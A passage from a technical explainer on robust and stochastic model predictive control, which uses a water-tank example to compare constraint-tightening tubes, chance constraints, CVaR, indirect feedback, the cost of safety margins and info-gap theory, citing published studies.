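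- Two steps ahead, 9.65 + 0.05 = 9.7 m.
- Three steps ahead, a terminal controller that covers half the distance to 9.6 m gives 9.625 m, and the remaining deviation of 0.025 m brings this to 9.65 m.

All three levels are exactly at their limits because, as a planned step comes closer in time, its limit relaxes by just enough to absorb the latest disturbance. Parsi, Anagnostaras and colleagues prove the general version in *Computationally efficient robust MPC using optimized constraint tightening*, where each margin exceeds the one before it by the largest effect that a single disturbance can still have at that point.

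Growing margins also change how the tank behaves. At every step, the controller plans for 9.8 m at the next one, so the level averages 9.8 m instead of the 9.6 m it averages when the rule with a gain of 0.5 makes all the corrections. The example has no limit on u, so each new plan can remove the whole deviation at once. The controller therefore acts as if it had a gain of 1, which makes it less tolerant of pumps that are stronger than modelled than it would be with a gain of 0.5.

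In a *homothetic tube*, the cross-section keeps the shape of S, but the optimizer chooses its scale at each step along with the planned state and input. In *Simple Homothetic Tube Model Predictive Control*, Raković, Kouvaritakis and colleagues (2010) describe how the scale α changes near the target with the rule α⁺ = λα + μ, where λ is how much of the old error remains after a correction and μ is the size of W relative to S. For the tank both are 0.5, so a tube that starts at zero grows to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 of its full size, which reproduces the margins of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35 m. The method adds one variable per step and, according to Raković and colleagues, requires only modest additional computation.

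The type of tube can change the route a vehicle or robot takes. In a simulation in *Robust adaptive MPC using control contraction metrics* (2022), a controller plans a path around obstacles. The rigid tube is too wide for the gap between them, so the controller takes a detour, while the homothetic tube is narrow enough to pass through. *Elastic tubes* are more flexible still, because each face of the cross-section can move separately. *Zonotope-Based Elastic Tube Model Predictive Control* (2025) lists a larger set of possible starting states and better performance as the main benefits of homothetic and elastic tubes.

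A third approach improves the correction rule. With a fixed K, the controller responds to every error by the same rule, and Parsi and colleagues note that there is no systematic way to choose K so that the margins are small. Under *disturbance feedback*, the controller instead sets a separate response to each past disturbance at each later step. Optimizing these responses while running lets it start from many more states, but the number of variables grows with the square of the horizon.

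Parsi and colleagues optimize the responses in advance to make the margins as small as possible. The controller then solves a problem no larger than plain MPC's, and in their simulations it ran about ten times faster than one that optimizes its responses at every step. It could usually start from more states than a fixed-gain tube controller, but sometimes from fewer. This can happen because the method minimizes the margins instead of maximizing the set of starting states, which is much harder to calculate, and smaller margins don't always make that set larger. The designer can check for a smaller set before the controller runs and require every margin to be no larger than the fixed-gain controller's.

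For the tank, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Margins at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Extra work while running | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tube | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 m | almost none | reserves the full margin from the first step |
| Homothetic tube | 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 m | one more variable per step | the shape of the tube is still fixed |
| Tightening optimized in advance | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 m | none | smaller margins don't always allow more starting states |

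The last row again assumes that u has no limit, so optimized tightening removes each disturbance in a single step. *Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC* (2022) concludes that no single method is best, because a less conservative tube generally takes more computing time.

### When the error depends on the plan

All of these calculations rely on the plan cancelling out of the error equation, which it no longer does if A and B are uncertain. If the tank's pumps and valves are up to 10% stronger or weaker than in the model, a planned rise of 0.6 m can add as much as 0.06 m to the error, while a plan that leaves the pumps alone adds nothing.

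The simplest remedy is to enlarge W until it covers the worst case. If u cannot exceed 1 m, the mismatch adds at most 0.1 m per step, so the bound on w rises from 0.2 to 0.3 m. With a gain of 0.5, the margin becomes 0.6 m and the set-point falls to 9.4 m. This margin allows for a 1 m input at every step, even when the tank level is steady.

*Robust MPC for Linear Systems with Parametric and Additive Uncertainty* (Bujarbaruah, Rosolia and colleagues, 2022) makes the margin depend on the plan instead. The method assumes that the true matrices lie within a known range and calculates in advance how strongly a mismatch can affect the predictions. The controller accounts for this effect as it plans, so a plan with larger inputs must stay further from the limits. In simulations, the controller ran 3 to 20 times faster than an existing tube method and could start from a region about 4% larger.

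Nonlinear systems are harder still, because how an error develops can depend on the system's position and speed. According to a published review of their paper, Mayne, Seron and Raković's results depend on linearity and do not extend easily to nonlinear systems.

Tightening can reduce the inputs available to the plan, as it does for the wheeled robot studied by Sun and colleagues. The robot has two driven wheels with a maximum speed, and disturbances such as sideslip push it off course. Because the real robot may face in a different direction from the planned one, the controller has to convert each planned movement into different wheel speeds. To keep those speeds within the limit, the plan may use at most 71% of the original input range, even if the disturbances are vanishingly small. Larger disturbances reduce this further.

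Sun and colleagues compared this controller with one that replans from the measured position and makes no corrections between plans. In an earlier version of the work, *Robust MPC for tracking of nonholonomic robots with additive disturbances* (2017), the tube controller tracked better once the robot had settled, but the other controller responded better before then because it could use more of the input range.

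A more general approach looks for a feedback rule that brings any two trajectories of the system closer together. In *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems*, Köhler, Soloperto and colleagues calculate this rule in advance, along with a function that measures the distance between trajectories. While running, the controller needs only a few numbers that bound this distance, so it can adjust the size of the tube as it plans. The principle is the same as in the tank, where the correction halves the error and the disturbance adds at most 0.2 m.

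If the designer finds such a rule, the guarantee has the same form as in the linear theory. *Bilinear Koopman-Based Robust Model Predictive Control for Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2026) states that if the real state starts inside the tube and the nominal trajectory respects the tightened limits, the real trajectory respects the original ones. The hard part is constructing the tube. *Robust adaptive NMPC using ellipsoidal tubes* (2026) calls robust tube MPC well established for linear systems, but notes that some nonlinear methods need intensive calculations in advance. Its method uses ellipsoids as the tube's cross-sections and solves a series of simpler approximate problems, with explicit bounds on the approximation error.

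### What the guarantee assumes

The linear theorem rests on ten assumptions:

| Assumption | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The system is linear, and A and B are known and constant. | The plan drops out of the error equation. |
| Every disturbance lies in a known, bounded set W, which also covers any modelling error. | The error set S has a known size. |
| The controller measures the complete state exactly at every step. | It can calculate the error and correct it. |
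| Some gain K makes errors die out. | S is bounded. |
| The limits X and U are correct and do not change. | Staying within them keeps the real system safe. |
| S fits inside X, and the corrections fit inside U. | The tightened limits leave room for a plan. |
| The designer has a terminal set and a simple controller that stays within the tightened limits. | The shifted plan can gain a final step. |
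| The planning problem has a solution at the start. | The recursive argument has a starting point. |
| The solver finds an allowed plan in time, or falls back on the shifted one, and the actuators carry it out. | The real input matches the one in the proof. |
| The cost increases with distance from a fixed target, and the terminal cost falls by at least the cost of each step under the simple controller. | The state converges to S. The limits hold without this assumption. |

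The original proofs also assume convex sets with flat faces. This assumption keeps the calculations manageable, but the shifted-plan argument does not require it.

An engineer can check by calculation whether K works, the tube fits, the terminal set is invariant and the first problem has a solution. The assumptions about the dynamics, the measurements, the limits and W concern the physical plant, and no calculation within the model can confirm them.

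The theorem does not use probabilities. It holds for any disturbance that stays in W, whether random, constant or chosen by an opponent. It cannot cover the Gaussian version of the tank, where the disturbance has no maximum size and every set-point leaves some chance of an overflow.

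## What does a chance constraint permit, and what does it guarantee?

No set-point rules out an overflow when the disturbances are Gaussian, so the engineer has to decide how large a chance of overflow to accept. A *chance constraint* requires the level to stay at or below 10 m with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the largest overflow probability the engineer will accept. Engineers call MPC with such constraints stochastic MPC.

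### From a probability to a margin

As with tubes, the real level differs from the planned level z by an error e, which follows e⁺ = 0.5e + w. If the error starts at zero, it is Gaussian with mean zero at every later step, and its variance follows

next variance = 0.25 × variance + 0.01

The standard deviation is 0.1 m after one step and 0.112 m after two, and it approaches √(0.01 ÷ 0.75) = 0.115 m. The designer can again calculate these values before the controller runs.

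The tank does not overflow as long as e is at most 10 − z. If e has standard deviation σ, this happens with probability at least 1 − ε exactly when

z ≤ 10 − q(ε) × σ

Here q(ε) is the number of standard deviations above its mean that a Gaussian variable exceeds with probability ε. With several state variables and a limit of the form hᵀx ≤ b, the same formula holds with b in place of 10, hᵀz in place of z, and √(hᵀΣh) in place of σ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the error. Once this formula replaces the chance constraint, the planning problem contains no random quantities, so any ordinary solver can handle it. Ayton and Levine (2016), in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, an MIT teaching note, call this step "determinizing" the constraint.

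The multiplier q(ε) depends on the Gaussian shape. If the engineer knows only the mean and standard deviation, the multiplier has to be √((1 − ε) ÷ ε). Sun, Cescon and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets*, build on this more cautious version. For the tank's steady error, the two formulas give:

| ε | q(ε) | Margin if the error is Gaussian | Margin for any shape |
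|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 0.19 m | 0.50 m |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.27 m | 1.15 m |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.36 m | 3.65 m |

Under the Gaussian assumption, lowering ε from 5% to 0.1% increases the margin by only 17 cm. Without that assumption, the margin at 0.1% takes up more than a third of the tank. The smaller ε is, the more the margin depends on the far tail of the distribution, where the engineer has the fewest observations to check the distribution against.

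The robust set-point of 9.6 m can also be read as a chance constraint. If the disturbances are Gaussian, a tank at that level overflows about once in 3,800 steps.

### Risk as a budget

An *individual* chance constraint covers one limit at one step. A *joint* chance constraint requires several limits, or one limit over several steps, to hold together with probability at least 1 − ε. In the doctoral thesis *Model-Based Predictive Control Under Uncertainty*, Wang (2024) considers individual constraints less meaningful, because an engineer usually wants the system to be inside all its limits at once. Wang suspects that individual constraints are popular because they are easier to compute.

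*Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) notes that joint constraints are generally nonconvex and intractable. The standard workaround is Boole's inequality, by which the probability of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate failure probabilities. The designer can therefore divide the total risk among the individual constraints and give each its own margin to ensure that the joint constraint holds. The result is somewhat too cautious when failures tend to coincide, because the sum counts them more than once.

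The risk doesn't have to be divided equally. Ayton and Levine's example is a racecar that must finish as fast as possible with at most a 0.1% chance of leaving the track. If every point on the route gets the same share of the risk, the car keeps the same distance from the edge everywhere and takes a long path round the corner. But driving closer to the edge on the straight saves no time. If the car takes most of its risk at the corner instead, it can follow a shorter line and finish sooner, with the same total chance of leaving the track.

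Iterative risk allocation finds such a division automatically:

1. Divide the total risk equally among the constraints.
2. Convert each share into a margin and solve the planning problem.
3. Calculate how much risk the solution actually takes at each constraint. A constraint is active if the solution uses nearly all of its share.
4. Take some of the unused risk from the inactive constraints, divide it among the active ones, and return to step 2 until the result stops improving.

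No round can make the result worse, because the previous solution still satisfies the new margins.

The tank shows the same effect. Suppose that water will be worth ten times as much tomorrow as today, and the engineer accepts a 2% total chance of an overflow over the two days. An equal split gives each day a risk of 1% and a margin of 0.27 m. The best split gives about 1.86% to tomorrow and 0.14% to today, with margins of 0.24 m and 0.35 m. Compared with the equal split, the tank holds 3 cm more tomorrow, when water is worth more, and 8 cm less today.

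When higher levels are always worth more, the optimizer uses all the risk that ε allows, because any unused risk means less water. The best plan therefore lies exactly on the tightened limit, and the actual overflow rate is 1%, even if the engineer meant that figure only as a maximum.

Dividing the allowed violation probability equally among limits can worsen a controller's performance. Karam, Tacchi-Bénard and Fiacchini (2026), in *A Stochastic Tube-Based MPC Framework with Hard Input Constraints*, simulated a chemical reactor with a total allowed violation probability of 20%. One of the controllers they tested divides this equally among the limits. With a single limit, its average cost was 67. With three limits, each received 6.7% and the average cost rose to 89. With five, the controller could not find a plan. Karam and colleagues' own controller had an average cost of 77 in all three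 cases. It uses one ellipsoid that contains the whole error with 80% probability, so adding limits does not reduce the violation probability available to each.

### How bad is a violation?

A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation but not its size. Suppose the water level stays within 0.2 m of the plan at 99.5% of steps. At the other 0.5%, somebody opens a sluice upstream and the level rises to 0.6 m above the plan. A margin of 0.2 m satisfies a 1% chance constraint, and it would still do so if the sluice raised the level by 5 m, although the yard would flood much more severely.

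*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) takes the size into account. It is the average loss in the worst ε share of cases, where the loss in the tank is the level minus 10 m. Sun and colleagues give the formal definition for a random loss Y:

CVaR(Y) = the minimum over τ of τ + (average of max(Y − τ, 0)) ÷ ε

For a continuous distribution, the best τ is the threshold that the loss exceeds with probability ε. The second term adds the average amount by which the worst cases exceed that threshold.

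A CVaR constraint requires this value to be at most zero. In the sluice example with ε = 1%, half of the worst cases are sluice events and the other half are ordinary errors of at most 0.2 m. If the sluice adds 0.6 m, a margin of 0.4 m is enough, since (0.6 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.4. If it adds 5 m, the required margin rises to as much as 2.6 m.

Any plan that satisfies the CVaR constraint also satisfies the chance constraint with the same ε. If the average loss over the worst ε share of cases is at or below the limit, then the loss in the mildest of those cases is too, and so is the loss in every case outside that share. CVaR constraints are convex whenever the loss is convex in the planned inputs, but chance constraints may not be. In its equivalent dual form, CVaR is the largest expected loss over a set of altered probabilities.

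For Gaussian errors, the change makes little difference. In *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* (Schießl, Ou and colleagues, 2026), the multiplier q(ε) becomes the height of the Gaussian curve at q(ε), divided by ε. The tank's margins become 0.24 m at 5%, 0.31 m at 1% and 0.39 m at 0.1%. An ordinary chance constraint of about 2% also gives a margin of 0.24 m, so the engineer could have achieved the same result by choosing a smaller ε. CVaR matters more when large errors are more common than a Gaussian distribution predicts. Even then it limits only an average, so it can still permit a disaster of any finite size if the disaster is rare enough.

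### One step, a whole run, or an average

Most chance constraints in the MPC literature apply to each step separately. If the tank has a 1% chance of overflowing at each step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one overflow in 100 steps is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

Lee warns that a constraint on one stage isn't automatically a guarantee over all stages or over indefinite operation. Wang makes the same point with the formula pᴺ, the probability that all N steps are safe when each is safe with probability p. The formula assumes that the steps are independent. If overflows always occurred in the same few runs, the chance of at least one overflow in a run could be as low as 1%, and if no run ever had more than one, it would be 100%. In the tank, half of each error carries over to the next step, so overflows come in small clusters, and the chance is a little under 60%.

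A constraint on the whole run, which Wang calls *mission-wide*, needs a larger margin than a constraint on each step. To keep the chance of any overflow in 100 steps below 1%, the engineer can give each step a risk of 0.01%, which requires a margin of 0.43 m instead of 0.27 m. A run of 10,000 steps requires 0.55 m. The margin grows slowly with the length of the run because the Gaussian tail falls steeply. Both margins exceed the robust margin of 0.4 m because Gaussian disturbances can be larger than 0.2 m.

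If the controller runs forever, a Gaussian disturbance will eventually exceed any fixed margin. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) shows that, even with unbounded noise, the probability of ever violating a limit can stay below ε if the chance of a first violation falls towards zero fast enough. This can happen when the variance of the noise decays over time, or when the noise is proportional to a state that is shrinking, but the tank's disturbances meet neither condition.

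*Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Liu, Ma and Chen, 2025) proves a guarantee for nonlinear systems that covers a whole run of T steps. The method shrinks the safe region by a distance chosen so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the real trajectory stays within that distance of the predicted one at every step. This distance grows with the square root of log(1/δ). It also grows slowly with T if two trajectories with the same inputs move closer together at each step. If they move apart, it can grow exponentially with T.

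Liu and colleagues tested the method with a required safety of 99.9% in 1,000 simulations each of a wheeled vehicle and a quadrotor, and every run was safe. This is weak evidence for the 99.9% figure, because a system that failed in 0.3% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure. The figure depends on the theorem, which assumes that the noise has no heavier tails than a Gaussian of known size and that the designer knows how quickly trajectories converge.

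Some requirements limit total violation over a long period. A building's comfort standard, for example, may allow a certain number of degree-hours outside the temperature range each year. Korda, Gondhalekar and colleagues (2013), in *Stochastic MPC framework for controlling the average constraint violation*, constrain a running average of past violations. The designer chooses a loss function, which can count violations or measure their size, and can give older violations less weight. While the average is within its limit, the controller must keep its expected value at the next step within the limit too. If disturbances push the average above the limit, the controller tightens the constraint until the average returns, which it does with probability one. The loss at any single step also has a hard cap, and the disturbances must be bounded.

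This use of past data makes the controller less conservative, but it also lets unused risk accumulate. Suppose the tank may overflow at 5% of steps on average, with all steps weighted equally. After 19 steps without an overflow, the requirement permits a guaranteed overflow at the twentieth, because the average would then be exactly 5%. If higher water improves the objective, the optimizer may choose that overflow. This would be a poor rule for a dam, but it is harmless for a comfort standard and may be what the designer wants there.

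### Why unbounded noise breaks the feasibility proof

The proof of recursive feasibility for tubes relies on the error set S, which bounds how far the real state can be from the plan, so that the controller can reuse the rest of the plan. No such set exists under Gaussian noise, because the state always has some chance of landing outside any bounded region around the plan.

Suppose the tank's pumps and valves can change the level by at most 0.3 m per step, and a storm lifts the level to 10.2 m. To keep the chance of overflow at the next step to at most 1%, the planned level must be at most 10 − 2.33 × 0.1 = 9.77 m. The lowest level the controller can plan for is 10.2 − 0.3 = 9.9 m, so the planning problem has no solution.

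One response is to assume that the noise is bounded. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies* (2026) does this, but notes that a bound isn't sufficient by itself. A plan that meets its limits only with a stated probability may still lead to a state from which no acceptable plan exists, so the method adds constraints to exclude such states. Another response is to switch to a recovery procedure when the problem becomes infeasible. Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback*, note that this usually loses the strict guarantee on how often the real system violates its limits.

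### Indirect feedback

Hewing and colleagues' solution keeps the measured state out of the constraints. At each step, the new plan starts from the state the previous plan predicted, even if the real system is in a different state. The tightened limits apply only to this planned trajectory. The measured state enters the cost function, so it still affects which of the allowed plans the controller chooses, and the correction rule responds to it as before.

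Recursive feasibility then follows from the same shifted plan used in tube MPC. The planned trajectory contains no disturbances, so the shifted plan satisfies every constraint regardless of past noise.

Because nothing resets the planned state, the error obeys e⁺ = (A + BK)e + w throughout the run, even though the controller keeps optimizing. Its distribution at every future step is therefore known before the run starts. If the plan keeps a margin that covers the error with probability 1 − ε, the real state stays within its limit with at least that probability, as the chance constraint requires.

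This probability applies at the start of the run, before the disturbances are known. It is a poor guide to the risk at the next step after a series of unfavorable disturbances. Suppose the tank's planned level is 9.73 m, the 1% set-point, and the real level has reached 10.2 m. The correction rule halves the error of 0.47 m, so the expected next level is 9.965 m, and the chance of another overflow is about 36%. The 1% guarantee still holds because such situations are rare enough across all possible runs. If the objective penalizes distance from a target, the controller could respond by lowering its plan, but if the objective simply rewards higher levels, lowering the plan would not improve it.

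In Hewing and colleagues' first simulation, a cart-like system had to keep its speed within a limit with 80% probability. Over 1,000 runs, the largest share of violations at any step was 8%, well below the permitted 20%. The cost here penalized distance from a target at rest, so the controller gained little from using up its risk. They then made the actuator only a fifth as strong as in the model:

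| How the controller uses measurements when planning | Largest share of violations | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| not at all | 21.7% | 130 |
| indirect feedback | 19.8% | 91 |
| indirect feedback with a penalty for predicted violations | 11.3% | 117 |
| starts the plan at the measured state when possible | 11.0% | 146 |

Indirect feedback stayed just within the permitted 20%, but no theorem guaranteed this, since all the proofs assume the correct model. Keeping measurements out of the constraints makes the proof work, but it also keeps the controller from becoming more cautious when the real system departs from the plan. The penalty in the third row restores some caution without affecting the proof for the correct model. *Stochastic Data-driven Predictive Control of Linear Systems with Sub-Gaussian Disturbances* (2026) uses a version of the method in the last row, which starts from the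 measured state if a plan exists from there and otherwise from the predicted one.

Schießl and colleagues extend the proof from chance constraints to CVaR and other risk measures. The proof requires only that adding a fixed amount to a loss raises its risk by the same amount, and that a loss that is always at least as large as another has at least as high a risk. Since the plan always satisfies its tightened limit, the risk of the real state is at most that limit plus the risk of the error, and this sum equals the original limit. In 15,000 simulated runs of a power converter, the limit held for each of the four risk measures they tried. The proof covers noise that is independent from step to step and has a known distribution. When the noise isn't Gaussian, the risk of the error is usually hard to calculate exactly, so the designer may have to estimate it by simulation.

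### Hard limits on the input

Indirect feedback as described so far also treats input limits as chance constraints. But a pump can't exceed its maximum output even 1% of the time. With Gaussian noise, the correction K × e will eventually require more than the actuator can deliver. The real correction is then weaker than the proof assumes, just as the submarine's control surface could move no further once it reached its stop.

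Karam and colleagues include this cut-off in the model. They look for a distance measure under which the error shrinks at every step, whether the actuator is working freely, partly limited or fully at its stop. In their reactor, the squared distance falls to at most 67% of its previous value when the actuator is free, and to at most 90% when it is at its stop. By estimating how often each case occurs, they get a combined figure of 68%, which allows much smaller margins than assuming the worst case throughout. With a tighter limit on one concentration, the controller found a plan using the combined figure but not the worst-case one.

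The result assumes that the noise has zero mean and known variance and is independent from step to step. It also assumes that the system is stable without control, because the error has to decay on its own while the actuator is at its limit. The tank does not meet this condition. An uncorrected deviation in its level neither grows nor shrinks, so new disturbances accumulate while the pumps are at their maximum.

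Karam and colleagues' controller needed about 1.6 milliseconds per step, compared with 52 to 146 for the controller that splits its risk equally. But the faster controller's margins come from Markov's inequality, a loose bound that uses only an average. Under the tighter concentration limit, this made its operating cost about twice that of the slower controller.

### When the assumed statistics are wrong

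A chance constraint is only as good as the probabilities behind it. One remedy is to take the margin from samples, as scenario and conformal methods do. Sun and colleagues instead protect against every disturbance distribution whose mean and covariance are close to the assumed ones. With a single variable, the distance between two distributions is

√((difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²)

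If the steady error's distribution can be up to a distance ρ from the assumed one, the margin grows by ρ ÷ √ε. Suppose the distribution of the tank's disturbance may be up to 0.01 m from the Gaussian by this measure. With a gain of 0.5, the steady error's distribution is then at most 0.02 m from the assumed one. This adds 0.09 m to the margin for any shape at ε = 5% and 0.2 m at 1%. The closed-loop proof gives a CVaR guarantee at each step for all of these distributions, including ones with unbounded noise.

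In the simulations, a small quadrotor has to reach the point where a wall meets the floor, with a steady wind blowing it towards both surfaces. Because the target lies on both limits, only the margins keep the quadrotor away from them. The chance constraint permits a violation probability ε of up to 20%. Ordinary indirect feedback, designed for noise with mean zero, kept a margin of 0.10 m from the wall. In a test with heavy-tailed noise and the strongest wind the new method allows for, about 12% of its flights were beyond the wall at any given time after the first four seconds. Its violation rate never exceeded 14%, so it met the 20% chance constraint, but it broke the CVaR constraint because the violations were too large. The new controller kept a margin of 0.45 m, and none of its 2,000 flights crossed the wall after the first four seconds.

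A controller that allowed for a larger variance reduced the risk but still exceeded the CVaR limit in tests with a stronger wind. The wind shifts the average error, and a wider spread around the wrong average doesn't fully compensate for that shift.

The guarantee holds only if disturbances are independent from step to step. It covers a constant wind as a shift in the mean, but not a gust that lasts several steps. Hewing and colleagues' original method can handle disturbances that are correlated across steps if the designer knows their statistics. Sun and colleagues also leave the choice of distance to the designer and name a data-driven choice as future work.

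The protection raised the quadrotor's cost by 17–18% in every test. A controller that knew the wind's true mean and covariance also met the CVaR limit in every test, but its cost was less than 2% above that of ordinary indirect feedback. Most of the extra cost therefore came from not knowing these values.

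## What does a margin cost, and does settling for less buy robustness?

A margin worsened the quadrotor's flight performance, and it leaves the tank with 0.4 m less water. The loss depends mostly on how valuable it is to operate at the limit and how much uncertainty the margin must cover.

### Back-off in process plants

Process engineers call the distance between the best operating point on paper and the one they actually use the *back-off*. To estimate its cost, they use the limit's *shadow price*, which is the amount by which profit would rise if the limit moved by one unit. For a small back-off,

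lost profit ≈ shadow price × back-off

and a plant with several limits adds up these products. A limit that the best plan doesn't touch has a shadow price of zero, so a small margin there is free. Where several limits meet, as they often do at the most economic operating point, the plant pays for a margin at each one.

If the best point lies away from every limit, a small move from it usually reduces profit much less. Profit is flat at the top of a smooth peak, so the loss grows with the square of the distance, and moving half as far loses a quarter as much.

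Better control reduces the back-off. With Gaussian disturbances, raising the tank's gain from 0.5 to 1 lowers the standard deviation of the level from 0.115 to 0.1 m. The margin for a 1% chance of overflow per step then falls from 0.27 to 0.23 m. The operator can keep the level about 4 cm higher, but the higher gain makes the loop less tolerant of model errors.

### The price of robustness

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim studied this cost for general optimization problems in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). The most cautious approach protects a constraint against all its uncertain numbers taking their worst values at once. Bertsimas and Sim let the designer protect against only Γ of the n numbers doing so. A linear problem stays linear under this change. If the errors are independent and symmetric, the chance of breaching the constraint is at most

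exp(−Γ² ÷ 2n)

Suppose the tank's disturbance of up to 0.2 m comes from 100 streams, each able to raise or lower the level by up to 2 mm per step. Full protection over one step takes a margin of 0.2 m. With Γ = 30, the margin is 0.06 m, and the chance of an overflow is at most 1.1%, because 100 independent streams almost never run high together. If one storm swells them all, the errors are no longer independent and the formula doesn't apply.

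In one of Bertsimas and Sim's examples, a planner chooses the most valuable load from 200 items, each of which may weigh up to 10% more or less than expected. Full protection against exceeding the weight limit reduces the value of the load by 5.5%. Accepting about a 0.6% chance of exceeding the limit reduces the value by only 1.5%.

### Heating and cooling a building

In *Use of model predictive control and weather forecasts for energy efficient building*, Oldewurtel, Parisio and colleagues (2012) used simulations to measure how much extra energy a margin requires. Their controller sets the blinds, lighting, ventilation, heating and cooling of a single room. It is designed to minimize energy use while keeping the temperature within comfort bounds, using imperfect weather forecasts. The researchers treated about 70 kelvin-hours of discomfort a year as reasonable, based on European comfort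 standards. One kelvin-hour is an hour spent 1 °C outside the bounds.

The researchers simulated a full year with archived forecasts and compared three controllers: conventional control, which follows fixed if-then rules; plain MPC; and chance-constrained MPC, which tightens the comfort bounds according to the statistics of past forecast errors. Plain MPC exceeded 70 kelvin-hours by more than conventional control did. Chance-constrained MPC stayed below that level in all six buildings they tested it on, and it used no more energy than plain MPC.

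The margin therefore did not visibly increase energy use in that comparison. But when the researchers varied the allowed violation probability for one building in Lugano, reducing discomfort from 70 to 40 kelvin-hours a year required 10% more energy.

Disturbance feedback kept the controller's margins small. Without it, the tightening grows quickly along the horizon and holds the room far from its comfort bounds, which wastes energy. The controller also used clearly more energy in all six buildings when it assumed that the last 24 hours of weather would repeat instead of using a good forecast.

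The simulations assumed that the controller could measure every state and had the room's occupancy times in advance. Oldewurtel and colleagues expect results in real buildings to vary with the quality of the model and the data.

### Racing with a margin

A racing car has reason to drive near the edge of the track. Hewing, Liniger and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious NMPC with Gaussian Process Dynamics for Autonomous Miniature Race Cars*, simulated a car whose physical parameters differed from the nominal model's by up to 15%. They recorded one lap under a controller that used the nominal model, then fitted a *Gaussian process* to 350 data points to correct the model. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that estimates both an unknown function and the remaining uncertainty about it. The new controller used the corrected model and kept a margin of one standard deviation of the car's predicted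 position.

The averages over 200 simulated laps with random noise were:

| Controller | Lap time | Track violation (mean square, × 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 9.55 s | 65.11 |
| True model | 8.76 s | 2.88 |
| Learned model with margin, all data | 8.80 s | 0.68 |
| Learned model with margin, simplified | 8.90 s | 1.20 |

The figures for the nominal model leave out eight runs in which the car lost the track completely. The controller that used all the data lapped only 0.5% slower than the one with the true model and had about a quarter as much track violation. But it took about 102 milliseconds to compute a plan, and the car needed a new one every 30 milliseconds. The simplified version computed plans fast enough, and its laps were 1.6% slower than the true-model controller's.

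These differences don't isolate the effect of the margin. The learned models also predicted the car's next state better than the "true" model, because they accounted for some of the error from dividing continuous motion into 30-millisecond steps.

The margin was also thin, at one standard deviation. The method's formula guarantees only a 39% chance of staying on the track with that margin, although the chance would be 84% near a single straight edge. A 99% guarantee requires about three standard deviations. The researchers also applied the margin to only the first half of each plan, to make the controller less cautious. The small loss of time therefore reflects mild caution and is little evidence of how much time a strict safety requirement would lose.

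*Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression* (2017) reports a similar experiment with physical miniature cars, in which each controller drove 20 laps. The average lap took 10.32 seconds with a poorly tuned nominal model and no margin, and 9.61 seconds with a learned model and a margin. The best lap improved less, from 9.65 to 9.27 seconds. The nominal controller reached higher top speeds but often had trouble when braking for slow corners.

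Caution can therefore improve average performance if it prevents serious mistakes. In this experiment, some of the gain came from better predictions, since the average error fell from 0.73 to 0.33, and the rest came from caution, which reduced collisions. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

### When the cost is losing the plan altogether

Averages of energy or lap time leave out cases in which the controller can't find a plan. *A Risk-Aware Adaptive Robust MPC with Learned Uncertainty Quantification* (Li, 2025) warns that margins for extreme and improbable disturbances can make the planning problem infeasible. *Less Conservative Robust Control of Constrained Linear Systems with Bounded Disturbances* (Ghaemi, Sun and Kolmanovsky, 2008) proves that a controller whose margins grow along the plan can start from every state that a comparable fixed-tube controller can. In the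 paper's example, it can also start from states that the fixed-tube controller can't.

In tube MPC, the controller can fall back on the shifted plan when the solver runs out of time. Ghaemi and colleagues' controller never optimizes while it runs. It starts with any plan that meets the tightened limits, then shifts and corrects that plan at each step. The limits still hold, and the state still converges to the same kind of error set. This guarantee comes from the tightened limits and the correction rule, so choosing a worse plan doesn't strengthen it.

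### Info-gap theory

Info-gap theory is a method for making decisions when models and data may be badly wrong. In *Info-gap Decision Theory For Engineering Design*, Ben-Haim (2005) recommends that designers use *robust satisficing* instead of maximizing performance under their best model. This means requiring adequate performance, then choosing the design that tolerates the largest error in the model.

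The method has three ingredients:

- a best estimate of the uncertain quantity, such as w = 0 for the tank
- a family of sets U(h) around that estimate, which grow as h increases
- a requirement that the design must meet.

The number h is the *horizon of uncertainty*, and it has no upper limit. The robustness of a design is the largest h at which the design meets the requirement for every possibility in U(h).

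For the tank, let U(h) contain all disturbances within h of zero, and require that the tank never overflow. With a gain of 0.5, disturbances of up to h can build up an error of at most 2h. The set-point plus 2h must not exceed 10 m, so

robustness = 0.5 × (10 − set-point)

The tank can tolerate no disturbance at a set-point of 10 m, 0.2 m at 9.6 m and 0.5 m at 9 m. A robust MPC designer starts with a disturbance bound of 0.2 m and finds the highest safe set-point, 9.6 m. An info-gap designer uses the same relationship in the other direction, starting with the amount of water the operator needs and finding how large a disturbance the tank can tolerate.

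If the operator needs a planned level of at least 9 m, every set-point from 9 to 10 m is adequate. Robust satisficing selects 9 m because it is the most robust of these. The designer satisfices on performance but maximizes robustness, so the method still searches for an extreme.

If the designer can also choose the gain, robustness equals the gain times the distance from the rim, for gains up to 1. The method then selects a gain of 1, which raises the tolerated disturbance at 9 m from 0.5 m to 1 m. But maximizing robustness to disturbances makes the tank less robust to stronger pumps and delayed readings, which U(h) does not include.

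### What the designer gives up

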